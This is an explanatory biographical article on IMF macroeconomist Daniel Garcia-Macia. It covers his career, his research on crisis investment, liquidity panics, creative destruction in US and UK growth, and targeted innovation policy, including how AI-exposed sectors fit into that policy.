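# Daniel Garcia-Macia: career, growth research and IMF work on generative AI

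## Who is Daniel Garcia-Macia, and what has he worked on?

Daniel Garcia-Macia is a macroeconomist at the Washington-based International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the economies of its 191 member countries and lends to those in difficulty. Since 2026 he has been a deputy division chief in its Strategy, Policy, and Review Department. His research covers economic growth, innovation, finance and public budgets. In June 2024 he and six IMF colleagues published *Broadening the Gains from Generative AI*, a staff note about taxes and public spending. He also wrote "How Destructive Is Innovation?" with Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow, a 2019 article on how far growth depends on firms taking over one another's markets.

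### Education and posts at the IMF

Garcia-Macia earned a BA in economics from Universitat Pompeu Fabra in 2009 and an MSc from the Barcelona Graduate School of Economics in 2010. He completed an MA in 2013 and a PhD in 2016, both at Stanford University. His current IMF profile, *Daniel Garcia-Macia*, lists these dates and those of his posts below.

| Years | IMF department | Post |
|---|---|---|
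| 2016–2018 | Research | Economist (Economist Program) |
| 2017–2018 | European | Economist (Economist Program) |
| 2019–2021 | European | Economist |
| 2021–2024 | Fiscal Affairs | Economist |
| 2024–2026 | Asia and Pacific | Senior Economist |
| Since 2026 | Strategy, Policy, and Review | Deputy Division Chief |

The Economist Program is the IMF's entry route for people with a recent doctorate. They rotate across departments for three years, according to the IMF's *Economist Program* page. The Research Department produces the IMF's general economic analysis and forecasts. Garcia-Macia worked on Italy, the euro area and the United Kingdom in the European Department, which follows Europe's economies.

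Fiscal Affairs specializes in public finance. Fiscal policy, a government's decisions about taxing, spending and borrowing, affects economic stability, growth and the distribution of income, according to the IMF's *Fiscal Policies* page. In the IMF's *Q&A with Fiscal Affairs Director Vitor Gaspar* (2024), Gaspar, then the department's director, described its two main activities as applied research on public finance and "capacity development", the IMF's term for training and technical help to governments. The department has about 400 staff, according to a job notice on UNcareer.

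Garcia-Macia's country assignments have included China, Cambodia and Myanmar. The IMF's Asia and Pacific Department monitors 37 member economies, according to its *Regional Office for Asia and the Pacific (OAP)* page. His present department, Strategy, Policy, and Review (SPR), works across countries. The IMF (2017) said it plays a central role in setting the organization's strategic direction and in designing, carrying out and evaluating its policies. It also handles relations with the G20 and the United Nations. The IMF's *Christian Mumssen, Director of the Strategy, Policy, and Review (SPR) Department* (2025) describes the department's work similarly.

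Descriptions of Garcia-Macia as a Fiscal Affairs economist are out of date. They probably come from an older version of the IMF's *Daniel Garcia-Macia* page, last updated in December 2023, when they were still correct.

### Doctoral research: why firms stop investing in a crisis

Garcia-Macia's main doctoral paper tried to explain the unusually slow recovery from the recession that began in 2008. His explanation starts with lenders charging more to finance "intangible" assets, such as research or a brand, than to finance machines. When a borrower fails, its creditors can sell its machines, but they recover much less from intangible assets, which are hard to seize.

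Garcia-Macia (2015), in *The Financing of Ideas and the Great Deviation*, built a model in which different kinds of firms invest in tangible and intangible capital and can default on their debts. In a financial crisis, default becomes more likely and investors demand higher returns for bearing risk, which widens the gap between the costs of financing the two types of capital. Firms cut intangible investment, which deepens the slump. The slump also lasts longer because firms learn from one another's intangible investment with a delay, so a cut in one year leaves other firms less to learn from in later years.

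He estimated the model on a panel of Spanish manufacturing firms, choosing its parameters so that the simulated firms resembled the real ones in their investment and financing. He then compared it with a standard model in which intangible investment does not respond to conditions. The standard model missed half of the fall in Spanish manufacturing GDP between 2008 and 2013, or more than half in the IMF working paper version (Garcia-Macia, 2017).

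The policy advice concerns young firms, which have the most trouble borrowing, especially for intangibles. In the model, transfers based on a firm's age speed up the recovery more than credit subsidies, which were EU policy at the time, or transfers based on a firm's size. This ranking comes from simulations, and he had no results from a real age-based scheme to compare with them. The estimates also cover only one sector in Spain, where the slump was severe. The mechanism is plausible well beyond Spain, but the figure of one half can't be assumed to hold elsewhere. In December 2023, his IMF page still listed the paper as under revision for the Journal of Monetary Economics.

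The Kauffman Foundation, which funds research on entrepreneurship, awarded him a dissertation fellowship in 2014 in connection with this project. Each year the program made up to 20 grants of $20,000, and it supported 208 dissertations between 2003 and 2018, according to the foundation's *Kauffman Dissertation Fellows* (2019).

The delayed learning in this model is a knowledge spillover, a benefit that one firm's or sector's research gives to others who did not pay for it. Spillovers matter for policy because a firm deciding on a research project counts only its own return. Suppose a project costs 100, earns the firm 90 and is worth 40 to other firms that learn from it. The firm will turn it down, although society would gain 30. This gap is the usual economic argument for public support of research, and much of Garcia-Macia's later work on government and innovation relies on that argument.

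### Liquidity panics

His other paper from the Stanford years, written with Alonso Villacorta, is about firms that hoard cash. It circulated at Stanford as *Macroprudential Policy and Liquidity Panics*. Macroprudential policy sets rules for banks to protect the financial system as a whole, such as requiring them to keep a minimum share of their assets in cash or something close to it.

In the European Systemic Risk Board version of *Macroprudential policy with liquidity panics*, Garcia-Macia and Villacorta (2016) set up a model with three dates. At the first date, firms divide their money between long-term projects, which pay well, and cash, which earns nothing but is available for unexpected opportunities. At the second date, some firms get such an opportunity and pay for it with their own cash or a bank loan. The investments pay off at the third date.

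Banks in the model differ in how well they monitor their borrowers, and only the bank itself knows how good it is. Ideally the weak banks lend their money to the strong ones, which pass it on to firms. But a weak bank may pose as a strong one, borrow from other banks and make off with the funds. Lenders protect themselves by capping what any bank can borrow. Write ρ for the gross interest rate between banks, R for the gross return on money that simply sits in storage, and θ for the fraction of borrowed funds that a cheating bank manages to keep. A bank that borrows φ for each dollar of its own and cheats ends up with R(1 + θφ). If it lends honestly to another bank it gets ρ. Cheating does not pay as long as R(1 + θφ) ≤ ρ, so the most that a bank can borrow per dollar of its own is

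φ_max = (ρ/R − 1) / θ.

For example, if stored money earns nothing (R = 1) and a bank that cheats keeps half (θ = 0.5), a bank can borrow 8 cents per dollar of its own funds at an interbank rate of 4 percent, and 4 cents at 2 percent. At a rate of zero it can borrow nothing, and the interbank market freezes.

Firms that fear a freeze hold more cash, so they need fewer bank loans. Lower demand for loans pushes the interbank rate down, which tightens the cap and makes a freeze more likely. Firms then have reason to hold even more cash. Garcia-Macia and Villacorta call this loop a liquidity panic. It can be self-fulfilling because hoarding cash makes sense for each firm if the others do it.

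In this model, a liquidity requirement can raise total productive investment. Economists commonly expect it to reduce investment in exchange for more stability, since it obliges banks to set money aside. But the requirement also reduces the supply of funds between banks and so raises the interbank rate, which weakens the temptation to cheat. A freeze becomes less likely, and firms hoard less and borrow more. Subsidies that encourage bank lending can have the opposite effect and prolong a panic. The result depends on the requirement moving the economy out of a bad equilibrium or keeping it from falling into one, and a theoretical model cannot settle how often real economies are close to such a shift. The paper was runner-up for the Ieke van den Burg Prize for research on systemic risk in 2016, and the Review of Financial Studies published the final version, Garcia-Macia and Villacorta (2023).

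### Papers written at the IMF

Garcia-Macia's profile lists twenty IMF papers dated between 2017 and August 2025, including "The Financing of Ideas". Their subjects largely follow his postings. Four concern Italy: how well household wealth cushions financial shocks, the insolvency regime for large companies, the effect of labor costs on corporate investment, and priorities for reforming service markets. Three deal with external accounts, which record what a country earns from, pays to and owns in the rest of the world. RePEc's *Daniel Garcia-Macia* page shows that he wrote two of these with Gustavo Adler and the third with a larger team. The third covers the IMF's method for judging whether a country's external balance is out of line.

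In Fiscal Affairs, he and seven colleagues wrote a 2022 survey of fiscal rules (standing limits on deficits, debt or spending) and fiscal councils (independent bodies that monitor public budgets). He also worked on climate policy, in two 2020 papers on cutting emissions in the European Union and a 2024 paper, with W. Raphael Lam and Anh Nguyen, on public debt during the move away from fossil fuels. In May 2023 he published two papers on inflation, one alone and one with Anil Ari and Shruti Mishra on whether the Phillips curve, the relation between inflation and slack in the economy, has become steeper.

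In *The Effects of Inflation on Public Finances*, Garcia-Macia (2023) examined the old suspicion that indebted governments profit from inflation. In quarterly data from 28 advanced economies for 1999 to 2019, the budget balance improved by about 0.5 percent of GDP when consumer price inflation rose by one percentage point. Tax revenue rose with prices almost at once, while public wages and benefits took longer to catch up. The gain peaked within two quarters and then faded.

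Inflation and budgets can influence each other, so a simple correlation would prove little. He therefore looked at inflation that came from jumps in the world prices of a country's commodity imports, which its own budget does not cause. This means the 0.5 percent figure describes imported inflation, and domestic inflation may have different effects.

To study debt, he used annual data on 85 economies from 1962 to 2019. For part of the data, he could separate the inflation that IMF forecasters had projected a year ahead from unexpected inflation. Only unexpected inflation lowered debt relative to GDP. When inflation is expected, lenders demand higher interest and spending adjusts sooner, so a government cannot plan on inflating its debt away. He excluded the pandemic years and any year with inflation above 30 percent, so the results are of little use for understanding extreme episodes. He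 cites an event study of large inflation surges by Blanco, Ottonello and Ranosova, which found that budgets worsened slightly in the second year, but by too little to distinguish from chance.

The remaining papers bring him back to growth. They include work with Julia Korosteleva on productivity in the United Kingdom, which the journal Research Policy published in 2025, a study with Rishi Goyal of what happens when countries split their technology sectors apart, and two papers on government support for chosen industries, one of them about China. Most research of this kind measures innovation through total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of combined inputs. In a common textbook form, output is

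Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α),

where K is capital, L is labor, α is the weight of capital in production, and A is TFP. Nobody observes A directly. Economists subtract from the growth of output the part that growth in capital and labor accounts for, and they attribute the rest to TFP. If output grows by 3 percent, capital by 3 percent and labor by 1 percent, and α is one third, the inputs explain about 1.7 points and TFP growth is about 1.3 percent. Better products and methods raise it, but so do errors in measuring the inputs, and this is a reason for caution with any claim about where TFP growth comes from.

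EconPapers' *Details about Daniel Garcia-Macia* listed 93 citations for the journal version of "How Destructive Is Innovation?" in late 2025, more than for any other entry, and one for the generative AI note. The site covers only part of the literature, and the note is much newer, but academic economists have clearly used the journal article far more.

### What his papers commit the IMF to

Garcia-Macia's results on inflation appeared in two IMF publications in the spring of 2023. The main results came out first in a chapter of the Fiscal Monitor, the IMF's twice-yearly flagship report on public finances. A team of eleven, including Poplawski-Ribeiro, Gonçalves and Garcia-Macia, wrote the chapter under the guidance of senior staff. A month later, Garcia-Macia published a working paper under his own name. The IMF publishes working papers as research in progress, to draw comments and start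 debate, and each carries a notice that the views are the author's and not necessarily those of the IMF, its Executive Board or its management. A Fiscal Monitor chapter gets more review and attention than a working paper, but it too presents the analysis of IMF staff.

The generative AI note belongs to a third series, the Staff Discussion Notes, in which staff members publish policy analysis under their own names. A note usually addresses policymakers more directly than a working paper and makes recommendations, so readers easily mistake it for an official position.

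None of these papers is IMF policy, because the people who write them do not decide it. The Executive Board conducts the organization's business. Member countries elect its 25 directors, singly or in groups, and the Managing Director chairs it, according to the IMF's *Executive Directors & Management Team* page. A staff paper may influence the Board or may reflect a view already common at the IMF, but it does not bind the directors or the governments they represent. Garcia-Macia's move to a department that helps design IMF policy does not change the standing of his earlier work, and all twenty papers on his profile appeared before he took up the post.

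## How much growth comes from firms displacing one another?

About a quarter of US productivity growth between 1983 and 2013 came from firms taking over one another's markets, and well over half came from firms improving what they already sold. These are the central estimates in *How Destructive is Innovation?* (2019), which Garcia-Macia wrote with Chang-Tai Hsieh of the University of Chicago and Peter Klenow of Stanford. The last working-paper version (2016, revised May 2018) sets out the model and the numbers in full.

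### Three channels of growth

Growth in the model comes from creative destruction, own innovation and new varieties. In creative destruction, one firm improves on another firm's product and takes over its market, as Apple did with Nokia's phones. In own innovation, a firm improves a product it already sells. In slides for a talk, Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow (2017) illustrate both with the Boeing 777, which was creative destruction relative to the Airbus A340 and own innovation relative to Boeing's older 747. New varieties are products that don't replace existing ones. *Tracing Productivity Growth Channels in the UK* (Garcia-Macia and Korosteleva, 2021) gives the example of an Indian restaurant opening in a town that had none.

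The case for research subsidies depends partly on the mix of channels. All three create knowledge spillovers, which are a reason to subsidize research, but creative destruction also involves what economists call business stealing, which weakens the case. Suppose a project costs 100 and earns the firm 120, but 70 of that is profit that a rival used to make. The project adds only 50 in new profit. Even if other firms learn something worth 40 from it, society gains 90 from a project that costs 100, yet the firm still goes ahead because it makes 20.

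Andrew Atkeson and Ariel Burstein estimated how much difference this makes, using a similar model in which firms choose how much research to do. Garcia-Macia and colleagues report that if a country spent about 1 percent more of its GDP on research every year, households would gain as much as from a 0.17 to 0.73 percent rise in consumption. If creative destruction played no role in growth, the gain would be 0.26 to 2.01 percent. The upper end nearly triples, but the two ranges overlap, so the answer also depends on other assumptions.

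### How each channel affects jobs

No economy-wide dataset records which products replaced which. Patents offer some clues, but many innovative firms never patent anything, especially outside manufacturing. Garcia-Macia and colleagues therefore used hiring and firing to infer how much growth came from firms displacing one another.

In their model, a firm is a collection of products, each with its own quality q, and labor is the only input. Buyers shift toward better products, so a firm's employment is proportional to the sum of q^(σ−1) over its products, where σ measures how readily buyers switch between products. With σ set to 4, as in the paper, a product that becomes 7.5 percent better needs about 24 percent more workers than one that stays the same, because 1.075 cubed is about 1.24. If a firm with one product takes over a second of similar quality, its workforce roughly doubles. Employment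 therefore changes by many small amounts through own innovation and by large amounts through creative destruction.

To compare growing and shrinking firms on one scale, the authors divide the change in a firm's employment by the average of its starting and final levels. A firm that doubles its employment has a value of 0.67, one that triples it has 1, a new firm has 2 and a firm that exits has −2.

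They first simulated economies with a single channel. In the simplest economy with only creative destruction, where every product employs the same number of people, most growing firms double and most shrinking firms lose half their products. A firm exits only when it loses all its products, so if a one-product firm exits with probability p, a firm with n products exits with probability p^n. Large American firms are about 16 times the size of small ones, so they would almost never close in this economy. About 6 percent of them actually exit each year, compared with about 8 percent of small firms. An economy with only own innovation changes too little. No firm enters or exits, and none loses more than a quarter of its workers in five years. Firms shrink only because improvements elsewhere push up wages.

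New varieties are harder to detect. The average firm had 22 to 24 workers throughout the period, and in the model a stable firm size goes with a stable number of products per firm. Growth in total employment can therefore be used to measure growth in the number of products. The share of workers at entrants, meaning firms less than five years old, indicates how much of the innovation comes from them.

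### Fitting the model to American firms

The data come from the Longitudinal Business Database, a US Census Bureau file of administrative employment records for every nonfarm private establishment. The authors dropped education and mining, combined each firm's establishments, and measured changes over five years. They also removed each industry's overall growth or decline, so that a general shift from factories to services would not look like innovation.

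The model has eight unknown parameters. Five are the rates at which the different innovations arrive, two govern how good the innovations are, and one is an overhead cost that determines the smallest viable firm. The authors chose them to reproduce ten statistics, or "moments":

- TFP growth
- the spread of firm sizes
- entrants' share of employment
- the job creation rate
- the job destruction rate
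- the share of job creation at firms that grow by less than a factor of three
- the size of the smallest firm
- the exit rate of small firms
- the exit rate of large firms
- the average size of incumbents relative to entrants

A computer simulates many firms over their lifetimes using trial values, calculates the ten statistics, and repeats this with new values until the simulated economy resembles the real one. The procedure matches TFP growth exactly, sets the smallest firm at one worker, and fits the other eight statistics to the data as closely as possible.

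Expected growth over five years, g, follows from the parameters:

E[(1 + g)^(σ−1)] = 1 + s_κ(κ_e + κ_i) + (s_q^(σ−1) − 1)·λ + (s_q^(σ−1) − 1)·(d_e + d_i) − δ_o·ψ

The second term on the right is the contribution of new varieties. Entrants and incumbents create them at rates κ_e and κ_i, and s_κ is their quality relative to existing products. The next term is own innovation, which reaches a product with probability λ and multiplies its quality by s_q on average. Creative destruction by entrants (d_e) and incumbents (d_i) follows. The last term subtracts products that are no longer worth their overhead cost, and is close to zero.

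For 1983–1993, the estimated chance that a product's owner improved it within five years was 69.1 percent. Another incumbent took over the product with a probability of 9.4 percent, and an entrant did so with a probability of 21.5 percent. These add up to 100 percent, so every product got better once per period. The average improvement was 7.5 percent, which makes s_q³ − 1 about 0.244. New varieties came only from entrants, at a rate of 11.8 percent of existing products and with 0.31 times their quality. The three contributions are then:

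- own innovation: 0.244 × 0.691 ≈ 0.169
- creative destruction: 0.244 × 0.309 ≈ 0.075
- new varieties: 0.31 × 0.118 ≈ 0.037

Adding them to the initial 1 gives 1.281. The cube root gives growth of 8.6 percent in five years, or 1.66 percent a year, which is the official TFP figure for the decade. A simple proportional split would attribute 60 percent of the total to own innovation, 27 percent to creative destruction and 13 percent to new varieties. Because the equation is not linear, the authors instead calculated how much growth each channel would produce alone, which changes the shares slightly.

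| | 1983–1993 | 1993–2003 | 2003–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP growth per year | 1.66% | 2.30% | 1.32% |
| Share from own innovation | 59.1% | 63.5% | 72.7% |
| Share from creative destruction | 27.5% | 27.9% | 22.7% |
| Share from new varieties | 13.4% | 8.6% | 4.6% |
| Share from incumbents, all channels | 67.5% | 77.0% | 79.2% |

Own innovation added almost exactly as much to growth in the last decade as in the first, a little under one percentage point a year. The slowdown came from the other two channels, creative destruction and new varieties. Garcia-Macia and colleagues write that creative destruction accounts for almost all of it, but in their estimates each of the two contributed 0.16 points less per year.

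Job creation is a poor guide to which firms produce growth. In a version of the model with one-year periods, firms in their first year created 31 percent of new jobs in 2003–2013 but only 9 percent of TFP growth. Firms older than 15 years created 36 percent of the jobs and 51 percent of the growth. Older firms do much of their innovating by improving their own products, which moves few workers.

Creative destruction contributed a larger share of growth in information and communication technology during that sector's boom. TFP in the sector grew by 11.8 percent a year in 1983–1993, 26.4 percent in 1993–2003 and 10.0 percent in 2003–2013. Creative destruction's share of that growth rose from 17 percent to 36 percent, then fell to 15 percent. By these figures, it accounted for about half of the acceleration between the first two periods, and own innovation for nearly all the rest. The authors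 are cautious about these results because their method treats each decade as a steady state, which poorly describes a sector that sped up and then slowed down so sharply.

### How much the answer depends on the method

The model fits one of its most important statistics badly. In 2003–2013, firms that grew by less than a factor of three created 36 percent of new jobs in the data but only 21 percent in the model. The model therefore produces too few small changes, and small changes are what distinguish own innovation from creative destruction. More creative destruction would widen this gap, but it would help correct another error. Incumbents in the model are only 1.5 times as large as entrants, compared with 3.2 times in the data.

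To fix this, Garcia-Macia and his coauthors let entrants take over products of below-average quality. The share of small changes rose to 25 percent, and incumbents still accounted for 82 percent of growth. They also point to a statistic they had not used to fit the model. Firms that shrink by more than a factor of three account for 80.5 percent of job destruction in the model, compared with 72.5 percent in the data. This suggests that the main estimate has too much creative destruction.

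Measuring innovation by something other than employment poses a more serious challenge. A firm that installs labor-saving machines may innovate without hiring anyone. The authors therefore used the Census of Manufactures to calculate how employment would have moved if it had followed firms' output or productivity, then adjusted the economy-wide job flows by the difference. The table also shows results without mergers and with one-year periods.

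| Job flows used, 2003–2013 | Creative destruction | New varieties | Own innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment over five years (main estimate) | 22.7% | 4.6% | 72.7% |
| Employment over one year | 10.9% | 5.6% | 83.4% |
| Employment, without mergers | 19.7% | 4.1% | 76.2% |
| Implied by output | 21.3% | 4.6% | 74.2% |
| Implied by productivity | 49.2% | 9.8% | 41.0% |

The last row reverses the ranking, so the results are robust to using value added but not productivity, although Garcia-Macia and colleagues conclude that they are robust to both. There are two reasons to give the productivity figure less weight. It applies a manufacturing pattern to an economy that is mostly services, and the calculation cubes each firm's measured productivity, so measurement errors can look like large gains and losses. Still, a reader who trusts productivity data more than employment data would conclude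 that creative destruction is the largest source of growth.

With millions of firms in the data, sampling error is small, and the standard error on the 76.9 percent rate of own innovation in 2003–2013 is 0.4 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the assumptions, several of which the authors discuss. They attribute every change in employment within an industry to innovation, so if firms close for other reasons, such as the death of an owner, they overstate creative destruction. If young firms stay small because they cannot borrow or have yet to find customers, the method understates what entrants contribute. It also treats spillovers from young and old firms as equally strong, although patent citations suggest that young firms generate more.

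The decomposition does not show what would happen if one channel disappeared. Incumbents may improve their products because they fear a challenger, in which case less creative destruction would also mean less own innovation. Or the threat of losing a market may discourage them from investing in it. So a government can't use the 23 percent figure to estimate how much growth it would lose by protecting incumbents.

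Other data give the broad result some support. In an earlier draft that covered only manufacturing from 1963 to 2002, Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow (2015) found that most growth came from incumbents and from improvements to existing products.

### The same method in the United Kingdom

Garcia-Macia and Julia Korosteleva applied the model to the UK's business register to find out why British productivity had grown so slowly since the financial crisis. The register covers about 99 percent of firms. They compared 1998–2007 with 2010–2019 and left out 2008 and 2009 because the model cannot produce falling TFP. The figures here are from the 2021 working paper, which preceded the Research Policy article.

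| UK | 1998–2007 | 2010–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| TFP growth per year | 1.69% | 0.46% |
| Share from own innovation | 50.3% | 26.8% |
| Share from creative destruction | 40.3% | 25.7% |
| Share from new varieties | 9.4% | 47.5% |

Before the crisis, creative destruction mattered more in the UK than in the United States, which may reflect Britain's lightly regulated markets. After the crisis, new varieties became the largest source of UK growth, mainly because the other sources fell sharply. The contribution from new varieties rose from 0.16 to 0.22 percentage points a year, while own innovation's fell from 0.85 to 0.12 and creative destruction's from 0.68 to 0.12. The parameters imply that the average improvement to an existing product shrank from about 8 percent to a little over 1 percent.

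The evidence for the finding on new varieties is thin. British employment growth rose from 0.7 percent a year before the crisis to 1.1 percent after it, and the method counts a growing workforce as a growing number of products. The estimate would be the same if the workforce had grown for unrelated reasons. Garcia-Macia and Korosteleva offer one independent check, a survey in which the share of start-ups reporting new products held steady in the UK and fell in the United States. They also warn that a later revision of the official data raised TFP growth after the crisis, which would increase the contributions of the other two channels. However, the model fits small job changes much better in Britain than in America. In Britain, they account for 32.5 percent of job creation in the model and 33.0 percent in the data.

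The sources of growth also varied by sector. In 2010–2019, creative destruction accounted for 40 percent of growth in information technology, 29 percent in retail and wholesale trade, and 47 percent in manufacturing, where there was little growth. The authors conclude that governments should concentrate on helping workers and capital move where creative destruction dominates, through retraining, faster insolvency proceedings and finance for new firms, and that support for research brings more where own innovation dominates. They expected a wave of creative destruction after the pandemic, based on firms' hiring forecasts in a survey that ended in mid-2021.

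### Later estimates

Klenow returned to the question with Huiyu Li of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. *Innovative Growth Accounting* (Klenow and Li, 2021) inferred each firm's innovation from how often it opened and closed plants, the market share of those plants, and the growth of its surviving ones. It also found that most growth in 1982–2013 came from firms improving their own products. But it attributed almost half of growth to firms up to five years old, three times their share of employment, while the 2019 article's method attributes between a fifth and a third to entrants. Large established firms employed a quarter of workers but produced only a tenth of growth. These results support the earlier conclusion about own innovation using a different method, though the two studies share an author and cover much the same period and firms. They also make the conclusion that incumbents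 produce most growth look much weaker.

The original model leaves out foreign competition, so only domestic firms can take over a product. Garcia-Macia and his coauthors had checked that job flows outside manufacturing, where trade matters less, were nearly the same as in the full sample. *A Global View of Creative Destruction* (Hsieh, Klenow and Nath, 2023) then added foreign innovators. After the US–Canada free trade agreement, both countries saw a sustained rise in the movement of jobs between firms. In their model, freer trade speeds up creative destruction and spreads technology between countries, and the gains are about ten times those in a standard model without innovation. Creative destruction can therefore account for a modest share of domestic growth and still play a large role in trade.

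Jo and Kim (2026) disagree more directly. Using US administrative data on firms, they concluded that a shift away from creative destruction lowers growth because creative destruction contributes more to growth than firms' improvements to their own products. In the 2019 article, both kinds of improvement have the same average size by assumption, so improving one more product adds the same amount to growth whether its owner or a rival improves it. That assumption rules out one possible reason for Jo and Kim's result.

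In VoxEU in 2025, Klenow stressed the destructive side of the 2019 results. He wrote that job losses at shrinking and closing firms add up to more than 30 percent of all US jobs over five years, mostly within narrow industries, and that only a prominent role for creative destruction can account for losses on that scale.

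## When should governments direct innovation to chosen sectors?

In two 2024 publications, Garcia-Macia concluded that governments should direct innovation to chosen sectors only if they know which sectors' research helps the rest of the economy and can keep politics out of the choice. One is a chapter on innovation in the IMF's April Fiscal Monitor, and the other is a paper with his IMF colleague Alexandre Sollaci, *Should governments use industrial policy to promote innovation?* (Sollaci and Garcia-Macia, 2024). He led the chapter, according to the paper's author note. Both publications cover industrial policy, which is government support for chosen sectors or firms rather than the whole economy. Recent examples include the CHIPS and Science Act in the United States and the European Union's Green Deal Industrial Plan.

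### What the Fiscal Monitor chapter recommends

Most of the chapter's advice is about research support open to every sector. The IMF team recommends combining public funding of fundamental research, grants for innovative start-ups, and tax incentives for applied research in firms. The team compared how much total research and development (R&D) rises for each dollar a government spends.

| Instrument | Added R&D per dollar | Best suited to |
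|---|---|---|
| Public research | $1.20–1.50 | Fundamental research |
| Tax incentives for R&D | $0.70–0.90 | Established firms |
| Grants (earlier studies) | $0.50–1.50 | Young firms |
| Patent boxes (lower tax on patent income) | Close to zero | – |

If an average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, increased its support for innovation by about half, or 0.5 percent of GDP, its GDP could eventually rise by up to 2 percent. Its public debt would fall by about half a percentage point of GDP over eight years, because a larger economy generates more tax revenue. Dabla-Norris, Garcia-Macia and colleagues (2024) repeated the growth estimate for a wider audience in *Industrial Policy Is Not a Magic Cure for Slow Growth*.

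The 2 percent is an upper figure that combines two uncertain steps. The team estimated the effect of tax incentives and public research from data on 40 countries, but governments there may have raised support because firms were already planning more research. The team then took the effect of research on output from other studies.

The chapter cites Garcia-Macia's 2019 article on the large role of established firms in innovation but warns against favoring these firms, which sometimes use patents to block competitors. Countries far behind the technological frontier gain more from adopting others' inventions. The team estimates that spending another 1 percent of GDP on education would raise these countries' GDP by 1.9 percent over the medium term.

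The team supports aiming research money at particular sectors only under four conditions:

- The government can identify and measure the wider benefits, such as lower carbon emissions.
- Research in the chosen sectors produces strong knowledge spillovers within the country.
- The government is capable enough to keep money from going to the wrong sectors, such as politically connected ones.
- The policy does not discriminate against foreign firms, which could provoke retaliation.

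### Why some sectors deserve more research than others

The first three conditions come from a model that *Industrial Policies for Innovation* (Garcia-Macia and Sollaci, 2024) sets out in full. The IMF Economic Review published the paper in 2025. The model builds on earlier work by Ernest Liu and Song Ma, who treated the economy as a network in which knowledge flows between sectors.

Patent citations show which fields learn from which. In American patents on threads and fibers, 14.2 percent of citations are to polymer patents, while only 0.4 percent of citations in polymer patents are to threads and fibers. Polymer research is therefore worth more to society than polymer firms earn from it. Without government intervention, scientists in the model spread across sectors in proportion to each sector's share of output, so too few of them work on polymers.

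A planner who counted the spillovers would choose these shares of scientists:

s* = (1/ξ) · β′ · [I − (Ω∘X) / (1 + ρ/λ)]⁻¹

Here β lists the sectors' shares of output. Ω records how much each sector learns from every other, X is the domestic share of that knowledge, and the formula multiplies the two entry by entry. The discount rate ρ is higher when the future counts for less, λ is the size of a typical innovation, and ξ makes the shares add up to one. The inverse matrix includes indirect help, as when polymers help fibers, which then help clothing.

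Suppose an economy has only two sectors, polymers and fibers, and each produces half of output. Polymer researchers learn only from their own field, while fiber researchers learn equally from both. All knowledge is domestic and ρ equals λ, as in the paper's calibration. The market puts half of the scientists in each sector, but under the formula the best share for polymers is two thirds. The government could reach that share by paying half the wages of polymer scientists. If only 10 percent of the knowledge were domestic, the best share for polymers would be 51 percent, and there would be almost no reason to intervene.

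Garcia-Macia and Sollaci applied the model to 117 sectors in seven economies. The United States has the most to gain, because about 70 percent of its patent citations are to domestic patents, compared with about 10 percent in many European economies. With perfect targeting, the US gain is worth almost 3 percent more consumption every year. A small economy can still benefit if it specializes in sectors that build on its own research, as Taiwan does.

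These gains are relative to neutral support, which subsidizes every sector. The model fixes the number of scientists, so neutral support only raises their wages. The model therefore can't show whether a government should spend its next dollar on targeted or general research support. Garcia-Macia and Sollaci acknowledge that general support can increase total innovation in practice. They also assume that scientists can change fields freely, so the results describe the long run.

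### How favoritism, mistakes and green goals change the answer

To include politics, Garcia-Macia and Sollaci changed what the government tries to maximize. It now gives each sector a weight of

β_i + θφ_i,

where φ_i is the sector's share of political influence and θ is how much the government cares about influence. They measured influence by how far a sector's prices exceed its costs, since firms with market power have more money and more reason to seek favors. As a check, they used American lobbying expenses and got similar results.

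In the two-sector example, suppose the fiber industry has all the influence. When θ reaches 1, scientists are again split evenly and the gain disappears. Above 1, the policy is worse than none. In the simulation for the United States, fairly modest favoritism makes the policy harmful, with the gain becoming a loss at a θ of about 0.3. For comparison, a θ of 0.5 would worsen the allocation of resources by a tenth of the gap between the United States and large emerging markets.

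Honest mistakes can do as much damage as political favoritism. A simulation replaced political influence with random errors, which could come from mismeasured benefits or mislabeled projects, and averaged the results of 500 draws. The errors were given the same spread as the paper's measure of political influence, so the simulation does not show how large governments' errors actually are.

Adding a preference for green innovation raises the maximum gain to about 6 percent, and the policy stays beneficial until θ exceeds 0.7. Much of this improvement is assumed. The model contains no emissions or climate damage, so the authors set the green preference to make green targeting worth two percentage points more than ordinary targeting, based on an outside estimate of the cost of climate inaction. When they assume one point, the policy becomes harmful at a θ a little above 0.5. The Fiscal Monitor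 chapter, published four months earlier, had lower maximum gains of 2 percent without green goals and 5 percent with them.

### Do governments choose the right sectors?

Garcia-Macia and Sollaci compared how inventors are distributed across sectors with how they would be distributed under the model, including green goals. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of each sector's squared percentage share of inventors. A higher index means that inventors are concentrated in fewer sectors.

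| Economy | Actual concentration | Optimal concentration | Correlation between actual and optimal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 557 | 278 | 0.31 |
| United States | 528 | 264 | 0.56 |
| Taiwan | 497 | 388 | 0.70 |
| Korea | 372 | 270 | 0.71 |
| Japan | 367 | 320 | 0.56 |
| Netherlands | 343 | 355 | 0.35 |
| Germany | 302 | 325 | 0.60 |

They conclude that leading economies favor broadly the right sectors, but that most do so too strongly, especially China and the United States. The first claim is overstated for China and the Netherlands, where the correlation is weak. More importantly, the table has no information about policy. American inventors may be concentrated in a few sectors because those sectors are profitable or easy to patent in. They reply that patenting differs between sectors in much the same way everywhere, so it should not explain large differences between countries.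 Other causes remain possible, such as market size or existing specialization, so the evidence for excessive concentration is stronger than the evidence that subsidies caused it.

### How AI enters the analysis

Many governments treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a priority for support. Garcia-Macia and Sollaci compared the model's best allocation with an index of how exposed each sector is to AI, and found no general reason to give exposed sectors more money. On average, research in exposed sectors does not help other sectors more than research elsewhere does, and exposed sectors are not necessarily greener.

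This provides little evidence on subsidies for AI research itself. The index dates from 2021 and measures how AI may affect a sector, and the authors could not separate out AI research in the patent data. They accept that such research could have larger spillovers. In the Fiscal Monitor chapter, the IMF team noted that corporate investment in AI had grown more than tenfold in a decade and that the technology had reached commercial use. They suggested prioritizing technologies that expand human capabilities and adoption in sectors with large social benefits. The June 2024 staff note also discusses public funding of AI.

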